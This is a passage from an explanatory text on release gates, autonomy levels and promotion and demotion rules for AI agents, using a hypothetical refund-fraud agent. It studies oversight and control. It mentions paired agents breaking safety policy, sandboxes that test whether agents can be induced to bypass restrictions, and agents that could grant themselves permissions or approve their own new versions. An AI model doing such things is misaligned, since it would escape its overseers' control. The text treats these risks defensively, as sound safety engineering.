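Experiments with pairs of agents suggest that developers should not assume the agents fail independently. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports that developers often multiply the reliabilities of a writing agent and a reviewing agent even though both are the same model with different prompts. In its preregistered test of 18,000 tasks, one agent handed work to another, and fixed rules scored the results. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the association between the two agents' failures. Zhao and colleagues had one agent start a task and a second copy of it continue in the same workspace. Both agents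 broke the safety policy in four times as many runs as multiplying their separate rates would predict. These agents did parts of a task and were not release gates, so the size of the effect may differ for gates, but multiplying the rates goes wrong in the same way.

Gates are less likely to miss the same faults if they use different kinds of evidence. Three sets of old refund requests would all lack examples of this year's new fraud. Old requests, deliberate attacks in a sandbox and a period of shadow mode are less likely to share a gap like that. If a model marks the answers at one gate, fixed rules, people or a model from another supplier can mark them at the next. The order of the gates doesn't change the percentages above, but it affects cost and risk, so organisations usually put cheap offline tests first.

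### Vetoes and subgroups

Within a gate, an average can hide a serious weakness. An agent that scores 98, 99, 97, 96 and 60 on five criteria averages 90, even if the 60 is for protecting customers' bank details. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI agents, recommends first setting hard caps on catastrophic events and broken rules, then improving success, speed and cost within those caps. Each cap acts as a veto, because good results elsewhere can't make up for exceeding it.

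A veto needs accurate marking. Suppose the company runs 3,000 cases and fails the agent for a single severe error. If the marker wrongly reports a severe error in one case in 1,000, a perfect agent will fail about 95% of the time. Qi and colleagues prefer fixed software checks for hard rules, such as whether the agent ran code without approval, and would reserve model judges for matters of degree. Where no such check exists, a person could review each apparent violation before the veto takes effect, as long as they use criteria written before the test.

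Subgroups need their own pass marks for a similar reason. Suppose the exam's 200 frauds include 160 ordinary purchases, of which the agent misses four, and 40 purchases from outside sellers, of which it misses six. The agent passes with 10 misses in total, even though it misses 15% of the frauds involving outside sellers. The survey likewise advises developers to report results for ordinary cases, unfamiliar cases and deliberate attacks separately, and never to average stress-test results with the rest.

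But each extra pass mark gives a good agent another chance to fail. With a limit of two misses in 40 frauds, an agent whose true miss rate is exactly 5% fails about a third of the time. If the company applied that limit to five subgroups of 40 frauds each, the agent would pass all five only about 14% of the time. The company therefore has to collect more cases for each subgroup, accept a looser limit, or set separate pass marks only for the few subgroups where a weakness would matter most.

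### Retests and early stopping

If an unfit system passes a gate 20% of the time, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts (1 − 0.8^5). The chance would be higher if the engineers learned from the failures.

Fit systems sometimes fail a gate through bad luck, so forbidding retests would hold some of them back. Allowing one retest at each of three independent gates raises a fit system's chance of passing all three from 86% to 99%, and an unfit system's chance from 0.8% to 4.7%. Whether to allow retests depends on how much worse it is to release an unfit system than to delay a fit one.

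The rule should treat a retest of the same agent differently from a test of a new version. If the company retests an unchanged agent, it should combine the results. An agent that misses 15 frauds out of 200 and then nine out of another 200 has missed 24 out of 400, or 6%, and still fails. Counting only the later result would turn this into a pass. A changed agent needs new cases and a fresh count, and the company has to allow for the number of versions it tries. For instance, to keep an unfit agent's total chance of passing at 20% over five attempts, its chance on each attempt must be only about 4.4%. Teams also tend to rerun failures and accept passes, which biases the results toward passing. Requiring a second pass to confirm each pass would cut the unfit agent's chance at one gate from 20% to 4%, and the fit agent's from 95% to 90%.

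Some exams can end early. An agent that has missed 11 frauds has already exceeded the limit of 10, so the company gains nothing for the gate by finishing. Stopping early for a pass is riskier, because a team that keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good may simply have caught a lucky stretch. A sequential test avoids this by fixing in advance how strong the evidence must be at each point. The classic method is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Suppose the company wants to tell an agent that misses 3% of frauds from one that misses 10%, with a 5% risk of error either way:

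1. Start a running total at zero.
2. For each miss, add 1.20, the natural logarithm of 10% / 3%.
3. For each fraud caught, subtract 0.075, the natural logarithm of 97% / 90%.
4. Fail the agent if the total reaches 2.94, and pass it if the total reaches −2.94. The limit is the natural logarithm of 95% / 5%.

An agent with no misses passes after 40 frauds, one with a single miss after 57, and one with two misses after 74. An agent that misses three of the first ten fails immediately. By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 73 cases on average for the better agent and 50 for the worse one, compared with about 130 for a fixed exam with the same error rates.

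Another approach uses a few checkpoints set in advance and divides the permitted error among them. *ProbeID* (2026) applies it to a gate that checks whether an agent's software tool is still the one the organisation approved. The gate evaluates the responses after 8, 16, 32 and so on up to 512 probes. It refused wrong tools after 12.5 probes on average, compared with 64 for a fixed gate. Accepting correct tools took longer, but the gate accepted 76 out of 77 within 128 probes. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) reports that an early-stopping rule for repeated questions cut the cost of model calls by about half without weakening the guarantee.

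Early stopping helps less when failures are rare. A system still needs to complete about 3,000 cases without a failure to show a failure rate below 0.1%. Only rejection takes fewer cases, since a system that fails 1% of cases would on average have its first failure after about 100.

### A published design with three tiers

Qi and colleagues combine many of these choices in a design for releasing agents.

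| Tier | Where the agent runs | What it must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 0, regression | Offline replays of past incidents and of runs known to be correct | No new failures on the most important cases and no broken rules in policy tests |
| 1, stress test | Simulations, sandboxes and deliberate attacks | Catastrophic events below a limit such as 0.1%, successful attacks below a limit, and no serious data leaks |
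| 2, canary | Shadow mode or a small share of live traffic | Few anomalies, with automatic rollback after a violation |

Engineers know the Tier 0 cases, so a pass shows that old faults have not returned but gives little evidence about new ones. The survey recommends that developers keep adding failures and near misses to this collection, including those found in shadow mode.

Tier 1 covers rare events and attacks that old records may not contain. The survey recommends two sandboxes, one to test whether the agent attempts unsafe actions on its own and another to test whether someone can induce it to bypass its restrictions. It calls the 0.1% limit a rule of thumb that many teams use for safety-critical work. By the formula above, showing a rate that low would take about 3,000 independent scenarios without a catastrophe, while 300 would show only that the rate is below 1%. Even 3,000 would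 establish the rate only for the team's own mix of scenarios, which may be harder or easier than real use.

Tier 2 combines two levels of authority. In shadow mode the agent's mistakes affect nobody, whereas a canary release gives the agent real power over a small part of the traffic. The survey's more detailed plan separates them, putting shadow mode before the canary release. The refund company should do the same and set a pass mark between the two.

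The three tiers use different kinds of evidence, which should reduce shared blind spots. But the design is a recommendation drawn from the literature, and Qi and colleagues do not measure how many unfit agents it would stop.

### Promote, hold or roll back

*How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a design that a company has run on its own commercial chat agent. Dogfooding means using one's own product to find its faults. The study covers 257 test runs over about three months.

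| Layer | What it tests | Main pass marks | Role in a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers to a bank of known questions | 80% of tasks successful, 95% of answers safe | Automatic gate, with optional blocking |
| 2 | Memory and coherence when a model asks follow-up questions | No release gate of its own | Information for the people who decide |
| 3 | Whether simulated users achieve a goal | 70% of conversations pass, 70% of goals achieved, at most 30% of users give up | Information for the people who decide |

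Under the written rule, a layer returns "promote" if it meets all its pass marks, "hold" if it misses some but at least 60% of its cases pass, and "roll back" if fewer than 60% pass. The release is blocked if any layer returns "roll back", goes ahead automatically if every layer returns "promote", and otherwise goes to a person.

The company's actual pipeline is less strict. Only Layer 1 is connected as an automatic gate, and it stops a release only if somebody has switched on blocking mode. This matters because the layers' verdicts differed greatly. Layer 1 returned "hold" in 29 of 83 runs and never returned "roll back". In 21 runs on its official set of scenarios, Layer 3 returned "promote" once, "hold" 13 times and "roll back" seven times.

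The single "promote" shows why a gate needs a retest rule. It came in the last of nine runs listed for 12 May, with a pass rate of exactly 70% on 108 conversations and a 95% interval of 60.2% to 77.3%. One fewer success would have put it below the pass mark. The eight earlier runs that day averaged about 62%. If the true rate had stayed there, the chance of at least one of nine runs reaching 70% would have been about one in three. This rough calculation ignores the other pass marks, which make a lucky promotion less likely. The engineers were also fixing faults at the time, so the improvement may be real. The company could check by running the promoted version again on new scenarios.

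Averages also hide some failures in the results. In the promoted run, only 60% of conversations in which the user wanted the agent to do something passed, as did 58% of those that asked for a comparison. Both figures are below 70%, but they come from only 15 and 12 conversations, too few for a reliable subgroup mark. In Layer 2, 15 conversations averaged 3.6 out of 5. Ten scored 5, but four scored 0 because the agent lost track completely after a good first answer.

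Maiorano argues that the layers complement one another because their quality scores barely correlate (between −0.15 and 0.14 in a run of all three). The layers do find different faults. Layer 1, for example, checks single answers, so it cannot detect an agent that forgets the conversation. Maiorano's earlier paper, *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), also found it useful to combine content scores with signals such as response time and whether answers had supporting evidence. The evidence measure was the best indicator of severe declines.

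The layers could still share a blind spot despite these low correlations. The chat agent runs on two of Google's Gemini models, and the larger one also judges the answers in all three layers. A fault that this judge overlooks lowers none of the scores, so the correlations cannot reveal it. In a check of 60 Layer 1 cases, the judge agreed with one human evaluator 80% of the time and with another 73% of the time, while the two evaluators agreed with each other 83% of the time. Nobody has made the same check for Layer 3. Maiorano acknowledges the risk and suggests using a judge from a different supplier.

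## How escalate-only operation works and how a system leaves it

In escalate-only mode, an AI system can add scrutiny to a case but cannot remove any. If the refund agent flags an honest request, staff spend extra time on it and the customer may wait longer. If the agent misses a fraudulent request, it still gets the same check it would have had without the agent. Once the agent can approve refunds, a fraudulent request it misses gets no further check, and the company pays it.

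Automation bias can weaken this protection by making staff less careful with unflagged requests. The mode also saves no labour, since staff still decide all 1,000 requests a day and also handle false alarms. But the company may catch frauds that staff would have overlooked, and it collects a record of the agent's mistakes on live cases before those mistakes can do much harm.

Many designs use the word "escalation" for nearly the opposite arrangement. In *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software around AI agents, an agent with "escalation triggers" acts by itself and stops for a person only when it detects a risk, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence. If it wrongly treats a case as safe, nobody reviews it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes both arrangements for an agent that classifies public-sector documents and emails the results.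 An expert must confirm each classification before the agent sends anything under one setting, while under the other the agent sends the results it is confident about and refers the rest. A company that buys a product with "human escalation" should ask what happens to the cases the agent does not escalate.

### Four modes compared

| Mode | What the agent may do | What happens to a fraud it misses | What the company can measure |
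|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Record an answer that staff do not see | Staff check it as usual | Misses and false alarms, against independent decisions by staff |
| Escalate-only | Flag a request or refer it | Staff check it, knowing that the agent did not flag it | Misses and false alarms, and how staff respond to flags |
| Draft for approval | Prepare a decision that takes effect if a person approves it | A person sees a draft approval and has to overrule it | How often people change the drafts |
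| Autonomous | Approve refunds and refer the rest | The company pays it | False alarms; misses only through audits or later evidence |

Shadow mode gives the cleanest comparison because the agent's answers cannot influence the staff. The company still has to recheck requests that only the agent flagged, because some may be frauds that the staff missed and would otherwise be logged as false alarms.

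In escalate-only mode, the agent's flags can distort its measured miss rate. Suppose the agent flags 18 of the day's 20 frauds, and staff recognise 95% of flagged frauds but only 70% of unflagged ones. On average they find 17.1 flagged and 1.4 unflagged frauds, so the agent's miss rate appears to be 7.6% when it is 10%. Medical researchers call this verification bias. The company can reduce it by having staff decide a random share of requests before they see whether the agent flagged them.

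In draft-for-approval mode, a person reviews every decision but starts from the agent's answer. A low correction rate may therefore mean that the drafts are good or that reviewers accept whatever they see. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a deployed system for scientific computing with three modes, "assist", "approve" and "autopilot". In "approve", the default, the agent may edit files in the user's own project without asking, but it needs confirmation to submit a job or write elsewhere in the user's home directory. One reason is that an agent able to change its own configuration without confirmation could give itself more permissions.

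Researchers have ranked levels of automation for decades, beginning with a ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank for remotely operated undersea equipment. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user:

1. As an operator, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent.
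3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user deals only with obstacles and with actions that need consent.
5. As an observer, the user can watch the agent or switch it off.

None of these levels is limited to flagging. Escalate-only mode is closest to the operator level because the agent carries out nothing by itself. The refund agent does, however, examine every request without being asked. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

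Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, so a developer can give a very capable agent a low level of autonomy. They propose certificates in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would apply to one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it after changing any of them. To find an agent's level, an evaluator would first run the agent alone and then add help, starting with simple approvals, until the agent reached a target accuracy. This procedure doesn't measure how serious the remaining errors are, so the evaluator would have to set a higher target where errors do more harm.

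### Counting misses before and after promotion

Suppose the refund agent does worse on live requests than its exam limits of 5% allowed, and a typical day looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Honest requests | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

While staff check all 884 unflagged requests, the company can count the misses, except for frauds that staff also overlook. After 30 days it will have seen about 60 misses in 600 frauds, which puts the miss rate between about 8% and 13%, with 95% confidence.

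Now suppose the company lets the agent approve every request it does not flag, leaving aside the money limits. Staff check 116 requests a day instead of 1,000, and the company pays two fraudulent requests a day without knowing it. The company sees only the frauds the agent catches, so if that number fell from 18 a day to 15, it could not tell whether the agent was missing more frauds or fewer people were attempting them.

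A random audit restores some of this knowledge. If staff check 5% of the unflagged requests, or about 44 a day, they will find one miss every ten days on average. Each miss in the sample represents about 20 in total, so three in 30 days suggest a total of 60. But so small a count is consistent with anything from about 12 to 175 misses, or a miss rate between 2% and 25%. The audit should take place before payment, so that staff can also stop the frauds they find.

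The company can learn more from the same effort by sampling unevenly. Suppose the agent gives each request a fraud score, and 150 of each day's unflagged requests score just below the level for a flag. If those 150 contain 80% of the missed frauds, staff could check 20% of them and 2% of the other 734. They would make about 45 checks a day and find a miss roughly every three days. To estimate the total number of misses, they would count each miss found among the 150 as five and each miss found among the rest as 50. The company should always keep sampling the low scores, because a new kind of fraud may well score low.

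Before promotion, the company needs to see enough frauds to judge the agent. By the formula in the previous section, it needs at least 29 frauds without a miss to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 10% (0.9^29 is 4.7%, while 0.9^28 is 5.2%). A company with 20 frauds a day sees 29 in a day and a half, but a smaller one may wait years.

| Frauds received | Time to see 29 if staff check everything | Time to see 29 in a random 5% of all requests |
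|---|---|---|
| 20 a day | 1.5 days | 29 days |
| 1 a day | 29 days | 19 months |
| 1 a week | 7 months | 11 years |
| 1 a month | 2.4 years | 48 years |

These are minimum times, because a single miss increases the number of frauds the company needs. At the lower volumes, the supplier will probably have replaced the underlying model before the company has seen enough frauds. A company that sees one fraud a month could add old and simulated cases, which have the weaknesses already described. It could also leave the agent in escalate-only mode indefinitely, which is reasonable if the volume is low enough for staff to check everything.

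### Setting the threshold for referral

The company can also lower the miss rate by making the agent refer more requests. This is a form of selective prediction, in which a system decides a case only if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. With a higher threshold, the system makes fewer errors on the cases it decides but sends more cases to people.

If the company tries several thresholds on old cases and keeps the most convenient one that seems to meet its target, luck will influence the choice, as it does when a developer picks the best of 20 versions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a method that avoids this. It needs a set of labelled calibration cases that played no part in building the agent. For a target miss rate of 10% and 95% confidence, one version of the method works as follows:

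1. List the possible thresholds from the most cautious to the most permissive, without looking at the calibration cases.
2. For each threshold, count the misses among the calibration frauds.
3. Calculate the chance of seeing that few misses, or fewer, if the true miss rate were 10%. This is the p-value.
4. Start with the most cautious threshold and accept each one whose p-value is at most 5%. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold accepted.

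Suppose the company has 200 calibration frauds, scores run from 0 to 100, and the agent now refers requests that score 60 or more. The results might look like this:

| Refer scores of at least | Misses in 200 frauds | p-value | Result | Honest requests referred a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | Below 0.01% | Accept | 390 |
| 30 | 7 | 0.05% | Accept | 270 |
| 40 | 12 | 3.2% | Accept | 180 |
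| 50 | 15 | 14.3% | Stop | 130 |
| 60 (current) | Not tested | – | – | 98 |

The company should refer requests that score 40 or more. A threshold of 50 missed only 7.5% of the calibration frauds, but 200 frauds are too few to rule out a true miss rate of 10%. The guarantee means staff must check 82 more honest requests a day than they do now.

This procedure is called fixed-sequence testing, and it needs no correction for the number of thresholds tried. If some thresholds on the list have a miss rate above 10%, the company can accept one of them only if it accepts the first of them it tests, because otherwise it would stop there. The chance of wrongly accepting that first one is at most 5%, however long the list is. The usual Bonferroni correction would divide the 5% among the five thresholds and require a p-value of at most 1% for each. The company would then have to use the threshold of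 30 and refer 270 honest requests a day.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, apply fixed-sequence testing to language models that judge which of two texts is better. A cheap model judges first and passes the comparison to a stronger one if its confidence is too low. If the strongest model is not confident enough either, the system abstains. For a chosen error rate α and failure chance δ, the system satisfies

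P(the model agrees with people | the model gives a judgement) ≥ 1 − α

with probability at least 1 − δ. The confidence measure matters because models tend to be overconfident. Jung and colleagues prompt a model several times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and average the probabilities it gives to each answer.

In one test they aimed for 90% agreement on pairs of summaries, with 500 calibration cases and δ at 10%, and repeated the test on 1,000 random divisions of the data. GPT-4 never reached the target when it had to judge every pair. When they chose the loosest threshold at which GPT-4 met the target on the calibration cases, it met the target on new cases in only 47.5% of the repetitions. Their method met it in 90.8%, close to the 90% it was designed for. It judged 55.7% of the pairs, slightly fewer than the 57.7% judged with the simpler choice of threshold.

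The refund company has to calibrate on frauds and control the miss rate, as in the table above. Guaranteeing agreement with the answer key would be the wrong choice, because an agent that approves everything would agree with it 98% of the time.

Both methods assume that future cases come from the same population as the calibration cases. Jung and colleagues tested a case where the populations differ, by calibrating on texts from one group of models and judging texts from another. The system still met its target more than 90% of the time. Fraud may change much more than this, because fraudsters adapt to whatever gets through. Suppose the agent misses 6% of familiar frauds and 60% of a new kind that makes up a fifth of all frauds. The overall miss rate rises to 16.8%, even though the calibration was correct when the company did it. Only new labelled cases, such as those from the audit, would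 reveal the change.

### The Digital Apprentice's promotion rule

Frameworks for AI agents often describe stages of autonomy without saying exactly when an agent should move up. For example, *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) defines four stages and bases progress on demonstrated reliability, but attaches no numbers to the stages. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) expresses the conditions for moving up as a formula. Its agent learns from a particular professional and holds a separate tier for each skill.

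| Tier | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Observe only | Watch the professional's work, with no outputs | Guides the agent's understanding |
| Sandbox | Produce isolated drafts | Reviews every draft |
| Draft | Produce outputs intended for use | Approves each one before it has outside effects |
| Autonomous | Carry out the skill under monitoring | Steps in when exceptions arise |

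The agent enters the sandbox after an observation period, once a person authorises it. For each later promotion, the rule divides the agent's outputs into windows of equal length that do not overlap. The correction rate ρ is the share of outputs in a window that a person had to correct. The agent moves up only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier: ρ(now) < ρ(three windows ago).
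- The correction rate is no higher than a fixed limit.
- If a validated quality scorer is available, a required share of the outputs in the current window reach its minimum score.
- A person has explicitly authorised the promotion, and the system has recorded this.

The system automatically withdraws a tier from an agent if the correction rate exceeds a separate limit or the inputs look too unfamiliar. To regain the tier, the agent must meet the whole rule again, including a new authorisation.

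An agent with no corrections in either window fails the first condition, because zero is not lower than zero. Meeting the condition is also weak evidence of improvement. If each window contains 50 outputs and the true correction rate stays at 8%, an agent will meet it by chance about 43% of the time. The company could replace the comparison with a limit on the correction rate, but a window of 50 outputs is small for that too. An agent with a true correction rate of 15% would meet a limit of 10% in about 22% of windows.

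For the refund company, the overall correction rate is a poor measure. If the agent in the example drafted decisions, staff would correct 98 honest requests it wrongly suspected and two frauds it missed, or 10% of the total. An agent that drafted an approval for every request would catch no fraud but need only 20 corrections, or 2%, so it would meet a 5% limit that the first agent would fail. The company would need separate correction rates for frauds and honest requests.

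Weber and Taneja also warn that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. They recommend monitoring reviewers and giving them occasional seeded checks. Similarly, once a system is promoted to the autonomous tier, nobody routinely reviews its outputs, so there are few corrections whatever the quality. The demotion rule should therefore use the correction rate in an audited sample.

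The pilot measured answer quality and did not test the promotion rule. It used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, with one model writing answers from a collection of professional material and another scoring them on six qualities. The average score was 0.717 when the first model only looked up passages, and 0.957 after the researchers turned the material into structured guidance on the professional's methods and style. When the prompts moved to a new topic, the average fell to 0.930 and the score for practical next steps fell to 0.770. The researchers then switched to a technique that combines several differing answers, which raised the average back to 0.957 and the score for practical next steps to 0.905.

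Weber and Taneja describe this as an illustration of the mechanism. They acknowledge that a model assigned the scores, on one body of material and before any human validation, and that they report no confidence intervals, significance tests or agreement between raters. The results give some reason to track several qualities separately, since the average fell much less than the score for practical next steps, but they don't show that agents promoted by the rule are safer than agents promoted another way.

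### Authority that depends on current evidence

The Digital Apprentice's rule relies mainly on past performance, but good evidence can stop being relevant before the agent makes any new mistake. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a control system that keeps checking whether the evidence for an agent's authority still applies. The person or organisation responsible for the agent sets a ceiling on its authority. Below that ceiling, the system works in four steps:

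1. It keeps only the evidence that is still valid and applies to current conditions.
2. It works out which claims that evidence supports, such as "this model has passed its tests".
3. It applies the organisation's policy to those claims to decide what authority the agent has now.
4. It answers each proposed action with "permit", "deny", "hold" (a required condition is still pending) or "escalate" (somebody with authority must decide). Only "permit" lets the action go ahead.

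If the refund company opens in a new country, the agent's exam result is still valid evidence of how it handled the old requests. But if the exam contained no requests from the new country, the result doesn't apply to them. The system could return the agent to escalate-only mode for those requests on the first day, whereas the Digital Apprentice would wait until corrections accumulate or its check on unfamiliar inputs detects the change.

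The agent may ask to act, but it cannot judge the evidence. Shajari requires that logic the agent controls be unable to rewrite the policy, the decisions about evidence or the record of the agent's authority. Tools that produce evidence, such as a safety evaluator, cannot grant authority. This separation matters most for agents that can change their own prompts, memory or tools, because such an agent could approve a new version of itself if it also judged its own test results.

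The two designs also differ in how much human approval they require. Weber and Taneja require a new human authorisation for every promotion. In Shajari's design, authority can return automatically when the evidence returns, as long as the authority stays below the ceiling and the policy allows it. This is quicker, but a mistake in the policy could repeatedly restore authority without human review.

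A demotion also has to apply to actions already under way. Suppose the agent approves a refund at 2.00 p.m., the payment waits in a queue, and the company withdraws the agent's authority at 2.05. A payment system that checks only for an earlier approval will still pay. Shajari's design gives each state of authority a version number and attaches it to every approval. When the authority changes, the number increases, and the payment system should reject approvals with the old number.

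Shajari tested a prototype on scripted scenarios in simulated trading. The prototype reduced and restored authority as the evidence changed, and a local gateway rejected outdated approvals before they reached the simulated broker. Shajari presents this as evidence for one implementation in one field, not as a general guarantee against harm. The design also works only if somebody has listed the conditions under which each piece of evidence applies and the system detects when they change. A new kind of fraud would not trigger a response if nobody had thought to monitor for it.

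### Rules for demotion

Several designs make demotion easier than promotion. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, grants autonomy separately for each class of task and withdraws it automatically when repeated tests or live results cross a threshold, for example after a model upgrade. Shajari describes a similar asymmetry in *Earned Authority*, a framework by Zhang and Zhang in which authority can shrink freely but grow only with specified evidence. This makes sense when a wrong approval does more harm than an unnecessary check. At the refund company, demoting the system unnecessarily creates extra work for staff, but demoting it late means paying more fraudulent refunds.

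Automatic demotion can act only as quickly as the audit detects a rise in misses. With a 5% audit, the promoted refund agent produces about three detected misses in 30 days. If three misses triggered demotion, ordinary variation would demote the agent in more than half of all months. Requiring seven would reduce the chance of a false alarm to about 3% a month, but if the miss rate doubled to 20%, the chance of detecting this within a month would be only about 39%. Auditing 20% of unflagged requests, or 177 a day, and demoting at 19 misses would raise that chance to about 87% with a similar risk of a false alarm.

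The company should also leave a gap between the levels for promotion and demotion. If it used an estimated miss rate of 10% for both, an agent close to that rate would be repeatedly promoted and demoted. It could instead require a rate below 5% for promotion and demote only above 10%. Some events should lead to demotion regardless of the estimated miss rate, such as a new underlying model, a new tool or a single approval above the money limit.

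Demoting the agent also requires people who can take the work back. With the 5% audit, staff check about 160 requests a day after promotion. If the agent returns to escalate-only mode, they must immediately take back the other 840 as well. If the reviewers have moved to other jobs, the company will have to delay refunds or leave a suspect agent in charge while it finds replacements. Before promoting the agent, the company should decide how many reviewers it can recall within a day and limit the agent's authority to the volume they could handle.

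## Experiments that test old exams against new ones

All the gates and promotion rules described above rely on exam scores, so it matters whether those scores hold on new cases. Researchers can check this by building a second exam to the same specification, with unused cases, and giving both exams to the same systems.

A lower score on the second exam may be due to teaching to the test or to harder cases. Comparing several versions of a system helps to separate the two explanations. The invented figures below show what the refund company might see if it gave both exams to three successive agents.

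| Agent | Old exam | New exam, if its cases are harder | New exam, if engineers taught to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 80% | 70% | 79% |
| June | 86% | 77% | 80% |
| September | 92% | 84% | 80% |

If the new exam's cases are harder, every agent scores lower on it, but the progress from March to September is still visible. If developers taught to the old exam, the first agent's score hardly changes on the new one, but most of the later progress disappears.

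### Two image benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two picture-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost ten years. They collected 2,000 new test pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, following the original labelling instructions. They then tested models from a decade of research on the old and new sets.

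Every model did worse on the new pictures, with the drops already mentioned of 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The rankings barely changed. On ImageNet, the top model fell to third place and the fourth rose to first, but these models were almost level anyway, and the two weakest stayed where they were. On CIFAR-10, a simple formula describes the results well, with both accuracies in per cent:

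new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

A model that scored 90% on the old pictures would score about 79% on the new ones, and a model that scored 98% would score about 93%. The better models, which were mostly the later ones, lost fewer points. If years of tuning had fitted models to the old test pictures, the later models should have lost more. The same pattern was weaker on ImageNet, where the slope of new scores against old was 1.11.

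Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were harder. To test this, they built other versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of correctly labelled pictures. Models scored about 12 points lower on the main version than on the original set, but about two points higher on a version with only the pictures that annotators agreed on most. The experiment could not rule out a form of overfitting that causes about the same drop in every model's score.

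The new pictures were harder even though the researchers had tried to match the difficulty of the old ones. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the difference to the matching itself. The researchers had matched pictures by the share of annotators who agreed that a picture showed the labelled object, but only about ten annotators rated each picture. Most pictures in the new pool were poor, so a high share was more likely to be luck there than in the original set, which earlier annotators had already filtered. When Engstrom and colleagues used 40 annotators per picture, the average share was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. Correcting for this bias left only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point average drop in accuracy unexplained.

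The refund company could make the same mistake when it replaces old exam cases. If one reviewer rates the difficulty of each fraud and the company picks new frauds with the same ratings as the old ones, the two sets may still differ in difficulty. Having several reviewers rate each fraud would reduce the problem.

### Competitions with a second exam built in

Kaggle competitions normally avoid the matching problem by splitting their hidden cases at random between the public ranking and the final, private one. A systematic gap between public and private scores is therefore unlikely to come from one set being harder.

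*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited these competitions as clear evidence that reusing a test set leads to overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* later checked 120 of them, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little overfitting. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was within two points, and neither score tended to be higher. Competitors had probably adapted the top tenth of submissions most to the public cases, but in the four largest competitions the gaps for those submissions were still at most about one point.

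Five accuracy competitions had larger gaps. One had a division that was not properly random, and another drew about 4,000 cases from only seven people. The other three had a public or private part with 90 to 209 cases. The researchers treated all five as outliers and suggested using at least 10,000 test cases to protect against overfitting. The refund company's exam has 500 cases, so it is closer in size to the outliers than to the competitions with smaller gaps.

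Earlier sections gave two reasons why overfitting is often mild: many exams offer more than two answers, and researchers tend to ignore small differences in scores. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) adds a third reason, which is that models trained for the same benchmark make many of the same mistakes, so luck has less effect on which one scores best.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* provides some evidence on these explanations. The researchers trained 36,000 models on five tasks. In each run they trained 30 versions with randomly chosen settings, then picked a winner twice, once with a separate validation set and once with the test set. On CIFAR-10, both methods picked the same version in almost half of the runs, so using the test set gained nothing in those runs. In 20 of the 24 combinations of model and task in the main results, the average gain was smaller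 than the ordinary variation between runs. The models' rankings also stayed essentially the same, as long as the researchers tuned every model on the test set.

Two of the tasks had about 4,000 cases each but different numbers of possible answers. Picking on the test set gained nothing in 41% of runs on a digit-recognition task with ten possible answers, but in only 13% of runs on a task with two, which was to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. This fits the idea that having more possible answers protects against such gains, although the models and training methods also differed.

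The experiment covers only the milder of the two problems with repeated use. The researchers chose all 30 settings at random, so no version was based on earlier scores. Overtuning means tuning so far that the chosen version does worse on new data than an earlier choice would have. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), which reanalysed earlier tuning studies, found none in about 60% of runs. Neither result shows what happens when software makes thousands of attempts and learns from each one.

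### School mathematics for language models

Developers of language models can also overfit without meaning to, because the training data may include the exam. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, looked for this in GSM8k, a school mathematics exam that had been public since 2021. They built a new exam, GSM1k, as follows:

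1. People wrote 2,108 problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three old problems and aimed for a set number of solution steps.
2. Other people solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. After a final quality check, 1,375 remained.
3. The researchers removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k, which left 1,205.

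The researchers checked in three ways whether the new exam was as hard as the old one, GSM8k. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. People solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones, so the new exam may have been slightly easier. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8k existed scored about the same on both exams.

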